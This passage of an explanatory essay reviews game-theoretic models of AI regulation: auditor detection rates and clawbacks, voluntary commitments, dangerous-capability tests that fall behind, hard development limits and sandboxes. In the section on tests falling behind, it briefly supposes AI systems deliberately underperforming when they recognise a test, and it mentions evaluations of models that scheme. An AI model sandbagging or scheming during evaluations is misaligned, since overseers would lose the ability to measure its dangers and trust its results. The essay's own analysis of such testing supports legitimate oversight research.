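A developer choosing for itself also has to consider a rival that behaves differently. If it is safe, it earns 1/2 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it earns *ps* against a safe rival and *ps*/2 against an unsafe one. When both kinds of rival are equally likely, safety pays better if 1/2 > *ps* + *ps*/2, that is, if

*p* < 1/(3*s*).

In a large population of developers that copy one another, the same condition decides which behaviour spreads more easily.

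Both inequalities above appear the other way round in *Both eyes open* and in the preprint. Since *p* is defined as the chance of no disaster, the printed versions would mean that society wants safety most when disaster is least likely. Han and colleagues, whom the text cites for these conditions, give them as above, and so do Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. The mistake seems to be confined to the text, because the charts in *Both eyes open* show developers choosing safety when the risk is high.

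The missing factor *s* in the printed payoff table matters more, because omitting it moves the upper edge of the zone from 78% to 71%.

### What the auditor's detection rate changes

Now add an auditor that catches 60% of unsafe developers and holds them to half the speed of a safe one. A safe developer with an unsafe rival now wins if the auditor catches the rival and the rival fails to overtake, which is worth 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. An unsafe developer with a safe rival earns 0.6*p* from the cases in which it escapes detection and 0.2 from those in which the auditor catches it but it wins anyway. Against an unsafe rival it earns 0.48*p*, if the auditor stops both developers completely when it catches both, as Bova and colleagues assume in a footnote. Safety is the better choice when

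0.5 + 0.4 > 0.2 + 0.6*p* + 0.48*p*,

which means a risk above 35%. The audit has almost closed the dilemma zone. The result is sensitive to the footnote, though. If the auditor only slows both developers, as in the payoffs of the previous section, the threshold is 41%.

The same sum for other detection rates gives the lowest risk at which developers choose safety:

| Detection rate | Speed advantage 1.5 | Speed advantage 4 |
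|---|---|---|
| No audit | 78% | 92% |
| 40% | 59% | 84% |
| 60% | 35% | 76% |
| 70% | 12% | 67% |
| 80% | 0% | 50% |
| *Society's own threshold* | *33%* | *75%* |

At 80%, auditors deter developers from skipping safety measures even when skipping them carries no risk, provided the speed advantage of doing so is small. This is overregulation, and it happens because the auditors are too effective.

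The developers' threshold matches society's at a detection rate of 61%, whatever the speed advantage, so a government can choose this rate without knowing that advantage. Bova and colleagues similarly found that a rate of about 60% works best, which suggests that they included the factor *s* in their calculations. However, the best rate depends on the punishment. It would be 45% if auditors could bar unsafe developers altogether, and 73% if auditors could only slow them to the speed of a safe developer.

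A government cannot simply choose a detection rate. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what rate a market of AI auditors would reach, or whether spending more would raise it much if it turned out far too low. A rate that is too high is easier to deal with. The government could tell auditors to skip some audits at random, as airport security does with searches, but Bova and colleagues doubt that this would always be appropriate for AI. They prefer to lighten the punishments while still requiring developers to correct whatever the auditor finds. Since high detection rates are hard to achieve for new technologies, they advise governments to aim for as high a rate as possible and soften the penalties later if necessary, which is easier than raising the detection rate.

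### Averaging over unknown risks

Bova and colleagues judge a payment without knowing the risk by averaging the change in welfare over every speed advantage from 1 to 5 and every risk from 0 to 100%, weighting each combination equally. A payment is robust in this sense if it does well on average over the range, which gives no special protection against the worst case.

Equal weights favour speed, because by the formulas above society prefers speed in 60% of that range. The dilemma zone makes up 27%, and in the remaining 13% developers are safe without an audit. If the range of speed advantages stopped at 2, the dilemma zone would grow to 46% and the region where society prefers speed would shrink to 31%. Someone who thinks that skipping safety work could at most double a developer's pace should therefore favour audits much more strongly than these averages suggest.

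Auditing also affects developers' earnings differently across regions. When the risk is 60% and the speed advantage is 1.5, deterrence raises each developer's earnings from 30 to 49. When the risk is 10% and the speed advantage is 4, two unsafe developers would earn 180 each without an audit. A good auditor catches them often enough to cut that to 115, a loss of more than a third, but does not make them behave more safely.

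A very generous clawback payment can do harm. Average welfare jumps once the payment exceeds the profit gap of 1, and raising it further brings more good auditors into the dilemma zone. But past a certain point, good auditing is profitable even among developers who will never respond, and auditors keep punishing them where society would prefer faster development. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend a modest payment, even though it leaves some unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone.

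The exact location of that point is unclear. Bova and colleagues show good auditing spreading among always-unsafe developers at a payment of 2, but their payoff table implies a break-even of about 2.8, because a good auditor of such developers keeps its payment only 36% of the time. A government that relied on the formula could set the payment too high.

Bova and colleagues consider chatbots that spread misinformation, with a risk centred on 50% and a speed advantage centred on 4. Society would prefer safety only if the risk were above 75%, so audits would mostly lead to overregulation. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the same 50% risk would be well inside the dilemma zone. People who agree about how dangerous a system is may still disagree about auditing it, because they disagree about how much time safety work takes. Bova and colleagues also note a common view that risk and speed rise together,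 which would put much more of the range inside the zone. Critics reply that safety work is better targeted when a capability is close, so going faster may not add much risk.

The number of competitors is also uncertain. In Han and colleagues' model, when more than two developers race, the dilemma zone expands upwards and the region where developers choose safety on their own disappears. With more entrants, it is more likely that at least one is unsafe and wins.

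The length of the race can reverse the advice. When the final prize is so distant that steady profits from intermediate products matter more, Han and colleagues find that developers tend to be safe without being pushed, and sometimes safer than society would like. In those cases they recommend less monitoring. In their example, developers in a race of 100 rounds need restraint at moderate risk, while those in a race of well over 10,000 rounds may need encouragement to take risks. A clawback designed for a short race could therefore be a mistake in a long one, and developers disagree about which kind they are in.

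### Harm to other people

So far a disaster has cost only the developer that caused it. Bova and colleagues relax this assumption in two ways.

In one version, a disaster hurts every AI company, for example because the public turns against the whole industry. The dilemma zone grows because disasters become more likely for each company, but developers also become easier to deter. Audits are then much more likely to do good on balance. This result depends on how the damage spreads, since Han and colleagues modelled shared damage differently and found that it did not change the zone's boundaries in a short race.

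The other version adds harm to the public that developers do not pay for. When this harm is about 20% as large as the benefit of having the new capability as soon as possible, audits improve welfare significantly more. If the harm is large enough, overregulation is no longer an important concern, and larger payments and higher detection rates become worthwhile. The harm changes only how society values the outcome. Bova and colleagues point out in the preprint that developers behave exactly as before, because the scheme does not charge them for the harm.

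A rough calculation, simpler than theirs, shows how quickly the balance shifts. Suppose that each disaster also costs the public *x* times the prize. Society then prefers safety when the risk exceeds (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *x*):

| Harm to the public | Speed advantage 1.5 | Speed advantage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 75% |
| 20% of the prize | 28% | 63% |
| Equal to the prize | 17% | 38% |
| Ten times the prize | 3% | 7% |

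The last row is probably more accurate than the first for the disasters that worry governments most. If so, most of the overregulation in the model would be regulation that the public wants.

### Private auditors or a state regulator

A government could employ its own inspectors instead of paying private auditors. Bova and colleagues compare the two and conclude that private auditors cope better with uncertainty because they can lose money. If developers are going to be unsafe however good the audit is, a good auditor regularly misses some of them, loses its payment and makes a loss. Auditors learn to stop investing in good audits, and developers carry on at full speed. This happens mostly where risk is low and speed is valuable, so regulation disappears roughly where society does not want it, without anybody having to measure the risk.

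The state regulator in the comparison has the same 60% detection rate but always works hard. It does better in the dilemma zone, where it consistently deters every developer. Outside the zone, it keeps punishing developers that society would prefer to leave alone, and the average loss is severe.

This comparison is unfair because only the private auditors can vary their effort. A state regulator could also audit thoroughly for a trial period, then scale back if developers who know how good the audits are still break the rules. It could do this without knowing the risk or the speed advantage, using much the same evidence that leads private auditors to leave. The comparison therefore shows only that a regulator able to stop auditing does better than one that cannot. A practical argument for leaving the decision to the profit motive is that agencies rarely volunteer to shrink. But the model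 does not include an agency's motives, so it cannot show that private auditors would be more willing to leave.

The safeguard also depends on the detection rate, because private auditors withdraw when they cannot deter offenders, whether or not society prefers speed. At a detection rate of 60%, they withdraw at nearly the same risks at which society prefers speed. At 40%, with a speed advantage of 1.5, they would also withdraw at risks between 33% and 59%, where society prefers safety but does not get it. Harm to the public widens the range of risks where this happens. If a disaster harms the public by as much as the prize is worth, and the speed advantage is 4, society prefers safety above a risk of 38%, but auditors who catch 60% of offenders deter nobody below 76%.

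A government also could not easily tell a sensible withdrawal from a harmful one. It would see lazy auditors and unsafe developers if the risk were low, but also if good auditing had lapsed in the dilemma zone. In both cases it would be discovering unsafe conduct and taking back payments. The government would benefit from the safeguard only if it did nothing in response to this record.

### Letting developers opt in

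Voluntary agreements are another way to deal with not knowing the level of risk. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who can promise each other, before they race, to act safely. The promise binds only if both make it. A developer that breaks it is slowed down as a punishment, while one that never promised may take risks without punishment.

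This works because developers willing to promise are safe only with a partner who also promises, and cut corners against anyone who refuses. A developer that refuses can therefore no longer exploit a safe rival. It has to compare a race in which both are safe with one in which both are unsafe, which is the same comparison society makes. At a speed advantage of 1.5 and a risk of 60%, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones, so developers do better by promising. At a risk of 10%, two unsafe developers earn 68 each, against 49 for two safe ones, so developers do better by refusing. Officials don't need to know the risk, because developers discover it from their own results.

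In simulations with 100 developers, those who openly took risks prevailed when risk was low, and those who kept their safety promises and punished cheats prevailed when risk was moderate. Punishing every unsafe developer, including those who had made no promise, did worse. It suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited society when punishers lost little and the punished developers lost a lot, and it left much of the dilemma zone unsafe when punishment was weaker. The agreements worked whether the other developer or an outside institution imposed the punishment, but if the punishment was inefficient, some developers promised safety and then cheated.

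Bova and colleagues suggest combining the two schemes. Auditors could enforce the promises, which would make cheating riskier, and the promises would cover the part of the dilemma zone that a modest clawback leaves unsafe. But if two developers both gain from a dangerous race, neither will make a promise, however much the public could lose. Bova and colleagues accept that voluntary agreements cannot replace binding targets when other people bear the harm.

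### Making auditors pay for disasters

The auditor penalties that Bova and colleagues tested also adjust to an unknown risk. A negligent auditor pays the penalty when it fails to prevent a disaster, so its expected loss rises with the danger of the technology. Bova and colleagues set the penalty at 5, about four times the clawback payment. A lazy auditor with unsafe clients would then expect to lose 0.5 at a risk of 10%, which is less than what it gains by being lazy, and 3 at a risk of 60%, which is far more. If the penalty were the only incentive, being lazy would become unprofitable at a risk of about 20%. The government does not have to calculate these losses, but auditors need some idea of the risk themselves, or time to learn from disasters.

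Bova and colleagues argue that penalties for auditors can be much smaller than those needed to change developers' behavior, because auditors do not gain the rewards of winning the AI race. They would not penalize an auditor that could show it had done everything possible and had not misled anyone about how confident it was.

A penalty is a weak deterrent for the worst disasters because an audit firm cannot pay more than it owns. Beyond that limit, greater harm gives the firm no further reason to be careful. And if the first serious miss is a catastrophe, the government learns which auditor was lazy too late for it to help much. Bova and colleagues raise a related doubt about their whole scheme, which is whether a government would learn that it needs auditors in time to change course. They suggest estimating detection rates early, from audits of other advanced AI technologies. They also suggest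 judging auditors by how well they spot small departures from safety rules, as long as the methods for finding small problems also work on large ones. Neither idea removes the problem, but both would provide evidence before a disaster.

### Who would take part, and who would watch

Good auditors might not enter the market. The model assumes that a lazy auditor will take part for zero profit and that there are always auditors to pay. An auditor that joins a market full of unsafe developers and does good work will lose money at first. Bova and colleagues concede that attracting auditors may matter as much as disciplining them, and suggest supporting new entrants. They also worry that large audit firms would buy up small ones.

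The model doesn't include capture of auditors by developers. A developer with a lot of money at stake could reward a friendly auditor with more than any government would pay, perhaps through future contracts or jobs. Audits would then be worse than no audits, because they would reassure officials who might otherwise act. Bova and colleagues reply that a developer would find it hard to collude with most of the auditors in a large market, especially with a public authority also watching. But developers in the model choose their auditor from those available, so a developer needs to collude with only one. The reply is stronger if someone else assigns the auditor.

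This danger is greater when there are few developers, because they can collude more easily. Having few developers also weakened the clawback in the model. Large developers sell in many markets and countries, and Bova and colleagues expect at least one of those markets to end up with too little auditing. They also assume in their model that good auditors affect all competitors equally, which is not true if a rival country has weaker requirements.

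The government still has to find out what auditors miss. Journalists might help, and some of the same researchers have studied whether they would. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, model commentators who advise the public on whether to use an AI product. A commentator can pay to investigate the developer or the regulator, or can save the money and guess. Correct advice improves the commentator's reputation, and wrong advice damages it. From their payoffs, investigating is worthwhile when

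cost of investigating < chance that a guess is wrong × (reputation gained if right + reputation lost if wrong).

If guesses are wrong one time in ten, a commentator has reason to investigate only when doing so costs less than a tenth of the value of the reputation at stake. The model holds this error rate fixed. But in a real market where most developers are safe, a commentator who always guessed "safe" would seldom be wrong and would have little reason to investigate. Newspapers could therefore lose interest at the same time as auditors. A government that relies on the clawback needs a source of information that it pays for even when nothing seems wrong, such as back-checks.

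Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, in which language models played the public, developers and regulators, and regulators received a reward for catching unsafe developers. The models were GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both now old. Game theory mostly predicted a trusting public, unsafe developers and lax regulators. When regulators' reputations were not public, the GPT-4o public was usually distrustful, and GPT-4o regulators enforced the rules more often as the reward grew. When reputations were public, GPT-4o moved towards trust and safe development, while the Mistral public still showed little trust. The results depended on which model played the parts, so the experiment is weak evidence about how human regulators would respond to such a reward.

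### When tests fall behind

A detection rate of 60% may also not last. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model what happens as AI systems become more capable than the tests meant to assess them. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale from 0 to 10 and give the tests a sensitivity *k*, which can differ along the scale. The evaluator reports the highest level of danger that any test reveals. If sensitivity is constant, the chance of failing to notice that a system has passed a danger threshold is

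e^(−*k* × distance past the threshold).

On average, tests understate the true danger by about 1/*k*, where *k* is their sensitivity. Tests with a sensitivity of 2 catch 86% of systems that are one unit past the threshold, while tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 catch 39%. If a missed dangerous capability counts as missed unsafe conduct, the weaker tests would deter developers with a speed advantage of 1.5 only when the risk is above about 59%.

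With the threshold at 5 and constant testing, even the weaker tests give more than a 90% chance of detection by the time systems reach level 10. But if evaluators run out of money for new tests and sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of no detection rises to about 10% for the stronger tests and 40% for the weaker ones. If the threshold is also above level 6, that chance exceeds 80% for both. An evaluator with an excellent record up to level 6 could therefore detect very little above it.

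In a simulation of competing developers, Bova and colleagues find that this pattern arises without any change in policy. Developers pay for many tests at first, then spend less on new ones as the rewards for speed grow. The early tests stay accurate for a while, so officials may believe they understand the danger just before the estimates go badly wrong. Accuracy would drop more sharply if systems deliberately underperformed when they recognised a test.

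Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests just beyond today's systems and tests for a distant threshold. Funding only the first leaves estimates further and further behind, and funding only the second gives no warning as systems approach the threshold. They also find that delay is expensive, because a government that starts late must build the tests faster and knows less about how quickly danger is growing. This strengthens the case for paying auditors before the risk is clear, but the payment should then reward work on tests for systems that do not exist yet. A clawback encourages this work only indirectly, by making auditors fear missing something later.

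The model assumes that tests never raise false alarms and that danger has only one dimension. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and concluded that they could not calculate the tests' sensitivities from the results. Both organisations report how often a model completed a task or schemed. Turning these figures into a detection rate would require further experiments on how often each test misses an ability that is present.

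## Free development up to a fixed limit

A government that cannot tell how often audits miss a danger can still limit how far a developer goes. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the best rule for a regulator that cannot tell what a developer will privately learn about its technology. Their solution is to let the developer do as it likes up to a fixed limit, where it must stop. In the September 2024 version, the developer also pays a fixed fee. The November 2025 version drops the fee unless the regulator wants revenue.

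### What the developer and the regulator want

The technology is either beneficial (*θ* = 1) or harmful (*θ* = 0). The developer raises the level of development, *l*, from zero and can never lower it. The level might be the computing power used to train a model or the number of people using a product. The developer and the regulator start with the same estimate, *μ*₀, of the probability that the technology is beneficial. As the level rises, the developer may see new evidence and revise its estimate, *μ*, but the regulator does not see that evidence.

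If development stops at level *l*, the public's payoff is *v*(*θ*, *l*), which rises with *l* if the technology is beneficial and falls if it is harmful. At an estimate of *μ*, the public can expect

*V*(*μ*, *l*) = *μ* *v*(1, *l*) + (1 − *μ*) *v*(0, *l*).

The developer's expected payoff, *U*(*μ*, *l*), has the same form but uses the developer's own gains and losses. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that, given the same information, the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, because the developer keeps more of the gains, bears less of the harm or is racing rivals.

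The regulator announces a transfer rule, *φ*(*l*), which is the amount the developer must pay if it stops at level *l*. An infinite payment amounts to a ban. The regulator wants the rule with the best worst case:

max over rules *φ* of the min over learning processes of E[*V*(*μ*, *l*) + *φ*(*l*)],

where *l* is the level at which the developer chooses to stop and *μ* is its estimate at that point. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule that achieves this "learning-robust".

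One of their examples supplies numbers. If the technology is beneficial, development multiplies everyone's consumption by *x* (where *x* = e^*l*). If it is harmful, development divides consumption by *x*. The regulator is fairly averse to risk, with a coefficient of 2, which means that it values consumption *c* at −1/*c*. Compared with no development, tripling consumption is then worth 0.67, while cutting it to a third costs 2. Suppose that everybody is 90% confident at the start that the technology is beneficial. The public's expected gain is

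0.9(1 − 1/*x*) − 0.1(*x* − 1),

which peaks at 0.4 when *x* = 3.

### The limit and the fee

Theorem 1 of the 2024 version states that this rule gives the regulator the best guarantee:

- *φ*(*l*) = *λ*\* for every level up to *L*\*, and infinity above it.
- The limit *L*\* is the level that maximises *U*(*μ*₀, *l*) − *U*(*μ*₀, 0) + *V*(*μ*₀, *l*), the combined gain of developer and public on the starting estimate.
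- The fee *λ*\* equals *U*(*μ*₀, *L*\*) − *U*(*μ*₀, 0), everything the developer would expect to gain by going to the limit without learning anything.

The developer accepts even a fee this large because it can ignore what it learns, so learning can only make taking part more attractive. The fee is the same wherever the developer stops, so there is no marginal tax (an extra charge for going a little further).

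In the 2025 version, the regulator ignores revenue and sets the limit to maximise *V* alone, which gives *x* = 3 in the example. A regulator that values revenue as much as public welfare would choose a looser limit, because the fee gives it a share in the developer's gains. If the developer's risk aversion is 1.4, that limit would be about 4.8.

The proof starts with the case where the developer learns nothing. No rule can guarantee the regulator more than the best payoff it can achieve in that case. The proposed rule achieves this payoff, because a developer that learns nothing goes exactly to the limit. If the developer does learn something and bad news makes it stop early, the regulator would have wanted to stop too, since the regulator is more cautious. If the developer doesn't stop early, it ends up at the limit, as before. Learning therefore never hurts the regulator, so the rule guarantees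 it at least the payoff from the case without learning.

In the example, the guarantee is 0.4. If the developer learned at the start whether the technology was harmful, it would stop immediately in the harmful case and go to 3 in the beneficial one, and the public would gain 0.6 on average. Without a limit, the public could gain up to 0.9 from the same developer. The regulator accepts the loss of a third of that gain because it cannot tell this developer from one that only hopes the technology is beneficial.

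The regulator still needs a starting estimate, *μ*₀, because the guarantee covers what the developer might learn but not errors in that estimate. In the example, the best limit is the square root of the odds that the technology is beneficial. If the chance of harm is 10%, the limit is 3, and if it is 0.1%, the limit is about 32. Experts who disagree about the risk by a factor of 100 would disagree about the limit by a factor of ten.

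### How growing confidence does damage

With no rule, a developer somewhat bolder than the regulator, with a risk aversion of 1.4, takes the technology to *x* = 15.6 at 90% confidence even if it learns nothing, and the public loses 0.6 on average.

Suppose the developer learns as it goes further. If the technology is harmful, an accident may reveal this, and the developer stops immediately. If no accident happens, the developer reasonably becomes more confident and continues. The worst case for the public is when accidents are just likely enough that, as long as none occurs, the developer's confidence stays high enough for it to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. The developer is confident enough to continue by its own standards, but a regulator with the same evidence would stop.

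This developer continues as long as the odds that the technology is beneficial are at least *x*^0.8. The regulator would want odds of *x*². The gap widens quickly:

| Highest level the technology can reach (*x*) | Developer's confidence there | Confidence the regulator would want | Public's average payoff, developer with risk aversion 1.4 | Same, risk aversion 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6 | 90% | 99.6% | −0.6 | −0.2 |
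| 100 | 97.5% | 99.99% | −4.1 | −1.0 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 99.9999% | −10.7 | −1.6 |
| 10,000 | 99.94% | 99.999999% | −21.2 | −2.0 |

At a level of 1,000, the developer is wrong only about once in 250 times, but the harm is then enormous. Each tenfold increase in the level multiplies the harm by ten and divides the chance that a harmful technology has got that far by 6.3, so the expected loss keeps growing. If the developer's risk aversion is 1.6, the chance falls by a factor of 16 instead, and the average payoff levels off at about −2.7. The dividing line is 1.5, so a small difference in attitude separates a limited loss from an unlimited one. Koh and Sanguanmoo, who plot the same two developers, give the general condition. If good technology makes consumption grow at rate *a* and bad technology makes it shrink at rate *b*, the loss has no limit when

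(regulator's risk aversion − 1) / (developer's risk aversion − 1) > 1 + *a*/*b*.

A little learning can therefore be worse than none. Koh and Sanguanmoo use this result to challenge a claim they quote from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that gradual release and learning from experience are the best way to make AI safe. They consider weak optimism natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because every year without a disaster makes people more confident. Their argument is weaker where early warnings precede harm, such as near misses that a developer would take seriously. The "unlimited" loss also depends on treating ever-lower consumption as infinitely bad. If the technology could do only limited harm, the loss would be finite, though possibly very large.

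### Why a tax is a poor substitute

Economists often prefer to tax a harmful activity rather than limit it. A simpler example from the 2024 version, with numbers in place of Koh and Sanguanmoo's symbols, shows what can go wrong with a tax. The developer gains 1 for each unit of development if the technology is beneficial and loses 1 if it is harmful. The public's payoff is the same, except that it loses an extra 0.4*l*² if the technology is harmful, where *l* is the level of development. At 90% confidence that the technology is beneficial, the public does best at level 10, where its expected gain is 4.

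A regulator might charge a tax of 0.8 per unit, which is the expected extra harm from one more unit at level 10. The developer, which expects to gain 0.8 per unit before tax, is then indifferent between stopping and continuing. If slightly good news raises its confidence that the technology is beneficial to 91%, each unit is worth 0.82 to it before tax, and it goes as far as it can. The public then loses about 275 on average if that limit is level 100, and about 35,000 if it is level 1,000. With a tax of 0.98, the developer would still continue if it were a little over 99% confident. A tax of 1 would stop it, but would also stop a developer that was certain the technology was beneficial.

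A linear tax does not always fail like this. In the consumption example, a constant tax on each doubling of consumption would eventually stop the developer, because its gain from each doubling shrinks as people get richer. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their condition for unlimited losses only to linear taxes under which the developer's payoff keeps rising with the level whenever the technology is beneficial. In the example, no fixed positive tax meets that requirement once the level is high enough.

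The regulator would still have to set the tax for a particular developer, and a developer with more to gain would go further under the same tax. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that only a hard limit prevents unlimited losses when the regulator does not know the developer's payoffs either and harm outgrows benefit at high levels of development. If politics rules out a hard limit, the regulator would do best to make the developer as cautious as possible, for example with a tax that rises ever more steeply.

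Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that a regulator concerned with average rather than worst-case outcomes would also choose a hard limit if it were unsure enough about developers' learning and preferences, since a small chance of an unlimited loss outweighs everything else. This argument is open to the same doubt about whether losses can really be unlimited.

### Moving the limit

Regulators also learn, so a permanent limit would hold back good technology. In what Koh and Sanguanmoo call an adaptive sandbox, the regulator loosens the limit as it becomes more confident and tightens it as it becomes less confident. It chooses the stopping point that maximises the public's expected payoff based only on its own information, including what it expects to learn from further development.

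A developer's confidence that its technology is safe does not change the limit. A company that reaches the limit and declares the technology safe may have excellent evidence or be only weakly optimistic, and it has reason to say the same thing either way. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that asking for reports cannot improve the result the regulator can guarantee, because in the worst case the developer knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. Reports might still improve the result in other cases.

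The regulator also has no reason to abandon the rule later. If a developer stops early, the regulator can infer that it too would have wanted to stop, so it would not offer easier terms. If a developer reaches the limit, the regulator cannot rule out that the developer is only weakly optimistic. When there are finitely many levels, this is the only rule that gives the best guarantee across all developer preferences and that a regulator would follow without a binding promise. The proof assumes that the regulator wants what the public wants, so it does not cover a regulator under pressure from lobbyists.

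An audit would change the limit by changing the regulator's estimate. Suppose that the developer in the consumption example has reached the limit of 3, and that the technology is then audited by someone who never raises false alarms. If the auditor would detect a harmful technology 90% of the time, a clean report raises the odds that the technology is beneficial from 9 to 90, and the limit rises to 9.5. With a detection rate of 50%, the odds rise only to 18 and the limit to 4.2. In general, if no further audit is planned, a clean report multiplies the limit by 1/√(1 − *d*), where *d* is the detection rate.

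The better audit raises the public's expected gain from 0.4 to 0.54, and the worse one raises it to 0.43, counting the cases in which the auditor finds a problem and development stops at 3. The better audit therefore adds more than five times as much. Doing the better audit before any development would raise the expected gain further, to 0.72, because nobody can undo the harm of having reached 3. But there may be little to test at that stage, which is the Collingridge dilemma again.

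These gains require an auditor that gives the regulator independent information, because the regulator can't safely use a report that merely passes on the developer's view. The audit also should not cost the developer more as the level rises, because a rising charge would be a tax below the limit and could discourage beneficial development. A flat fee or public funding would avoid this.

How much a regulator can learn depends on the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo call drugs "transparently learnable", because controlled trials give clear answers and the regulator mainly has to make sure companies report the results honestly. They consider AI more opaque. It is unclear how much can be learned from today's models about the dangers of much more powerful ones, so a regulator may have to pay for research the developer would not do. They leave open how much it should spend.

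Some harms become visible only with time, however widely people use a product. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) therefore add calendar time to the model and find that the best guarantee comes from capping how much the level can rise in each period, with the cap again depending on the regulator's information. A developer that moves more slowly than the cap allows can still stop at a lower level if bad news arrives, and the regulator benefits from this caution. Slower growth can also give people time to do safety research or build new institutions, and the result still holds when harmful technologies gradually become safe in this way. A speed limit requires auditors to measure the level every period. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about tenfold between annual checks.

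### Can anyone measure and enforce the limit?

The regulator needs a numerical measure of the level and someone to check it. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest training compute as one measure, and it is relatively easy to count. But a developer could stay below a compute limit and still make a model more dangerous by improving the training methods or giving it access to more tools. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the rule to several dimensions, with a limit on combinations of them, but this extension only covers a regulator that does not learn. The regulator would also have to measure every dimension that matters, since developers would put their effort into any that it left out.

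Small measurement errors are tolerable. In the consumption example, a developer that reaches 4 instead of 3 lowers the public's expected gain only slightly, from 0.4 to 0.375. If it reaches 9, the gain falls to zero, and beyond that the public would have been better off without the technology.

The assumption of irreversibility fits some kinds of development better than others. Once a developer has published a model's weights, others can copy them, and nobody can recall every copy. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, though customers who depend on it will suffer. Where a regulator can easily reverse a step, the fixed limit is too strict, because the developer could go further, see what happens and come back. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that knowledge is the hardest thing to reverse, since people who have learned how to build a bomb cannot unlearn it.

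A developer must stand to lose more by exceeding the limit than it could gain. A fine or a claim for damages may not be enough, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. In an appendix to the 2024 version, Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a developer that must pay for the part of the harm it would otherwise ignore, up to a cap. If that harm is *l*² at level *l* and the cap is 100, liability makes the developer behave as the public would wish only up to level 10. Covering level 20 requires a cap of 400. Beyond the level that liability covers, the regulator needs to be able to physically prevent further development, such as by cutting off computing power. It must act before the developer exceeds the limit, since it cannot undo the step afterwards.

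The limit has to bind every developer. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that in a race where all companies see the same evidence, every company goes as far as the one with the most to gain would choose to. A common limit would stop them all, but a national limit would leave foreign competitors free to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave international coordination to later work.

### Regulatory sandboxes

Governments already use something similar. In 2015, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority proposed a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies could try out new financial products for six months without immediately meeting all the usual rules, then apply for approval to sell more widely. By 2020, more than 50 jurisdictions had some version of this for finance. Some limit the length of the trial, others limit the number of customers or the size of deposits, and nearly all exclude certain uses.

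Drug trials in the United States are an older and closer match to the model. Each phase lets a company give a new drug to more people. The company can stop at any time, and the regulator can block the next phase. Critics say drug regulators are too slow, but Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that their results concern the form of the rule, not where the regulator should set the limit.

Financial sandboxes have sometimes worked less well. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a ten-year review by the legal scholar Hilary Allen, which found that financial regulators had become cheerleaders and sponsors for the companies they admitted, and that harmful products such as predatory loans spread as a result. In the model, this amounts to a subsidy below the limit. A subsidy does not weaken the regulator's guarantee, since the limit still holds, but it gives a developer a reason to carry on after bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo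 show that a rule without subsidies or other rewards for going further does at least as well whatever the developer learns, and sometimes better. (They compare it only with rules that do not alternate between taxing and rewarding development.)

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, where developers can build and test a system for a limited time before putting it on the market. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but in August 2025 only Spain had a sandbox running, and sixteen countries had announced no plans, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that won final approval in June 2026, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. It also creates an EU-level sandbox with priority access for smaller companies and allows more testing in real-world conditions outside sandboxes, according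 to *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026), from the industry group ACT.

European developers can stay out of these sandboxes and sell their systems under the ordinary rules. This is the main difference from the model, in which a developer that does not take part cannot develop the technology at all. The sandboxes also limit time rather than how powerful the technology becomes, whereas a developer that reaches the model's limit must stop until the regulator itself has learned more. Giving priority to small companies helps those that find the rules hardest to follow, but these companies are probably not the closest to a dangerous level of power.

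Developers also have less reason to enter a sandbox until the ordinary rules apply. According to the European Parliament's summary of the Omnibus, the obligations on high-risk AI systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. If member states meet their own deadline, the sandboxes, which are meant to help companies follow these rules, will open at least four months before the first of them applies.

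## Trial release before full release

A hard limit on development contains the damage that an overconfident developer can do, but the regulator needs evidence before it can safely move the limit. It could get some by first letting the developer release a system to a limited number of people. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a two-stage rule. The regulator first allows either full release or only a trial. After a trial, it uses the results to approve the system for everyone or withdraw it. In their model, this works better than taxes or liability when developers and regulators disagree about the danger, even if the regulator cannot tell what a developer believes.

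### How the model works

A developer has built an AI system that it could sell to *N* households in each of two periods, the short run and the long run. Using the system benefits the user but may harm other people, for example by making fraud easier or politics more polarised. Total harm is proportional to the number of users. Nobody knows how harmful the system is, and the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. The developer charges users everything the system is worth to them but bears little or none of the harm to others.

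A trial with *m* users produces information with probability

(*m*/*κ*)^*α*,

where *κ* is the number of users that guarantees an answer and *α* is between 0 and 1. Because *α* is less than 1, the first users add the most to the chance of an answer. A system that the regulator withdraws after the trial does no further harm.

When the expected harm from a user exceeds the benefit, each trial user has a net cost, *c*. Let *v* be the expected long-run benefit per household if the trial gives an answer and the regulator acts on it, and let *w* be the weight of the long run relative to the short run. The best trial size is then

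*m* = *κ* × (*αwvN*/*κc*)^(1/(1 − *α*)),

up to a maximum of *κ*.

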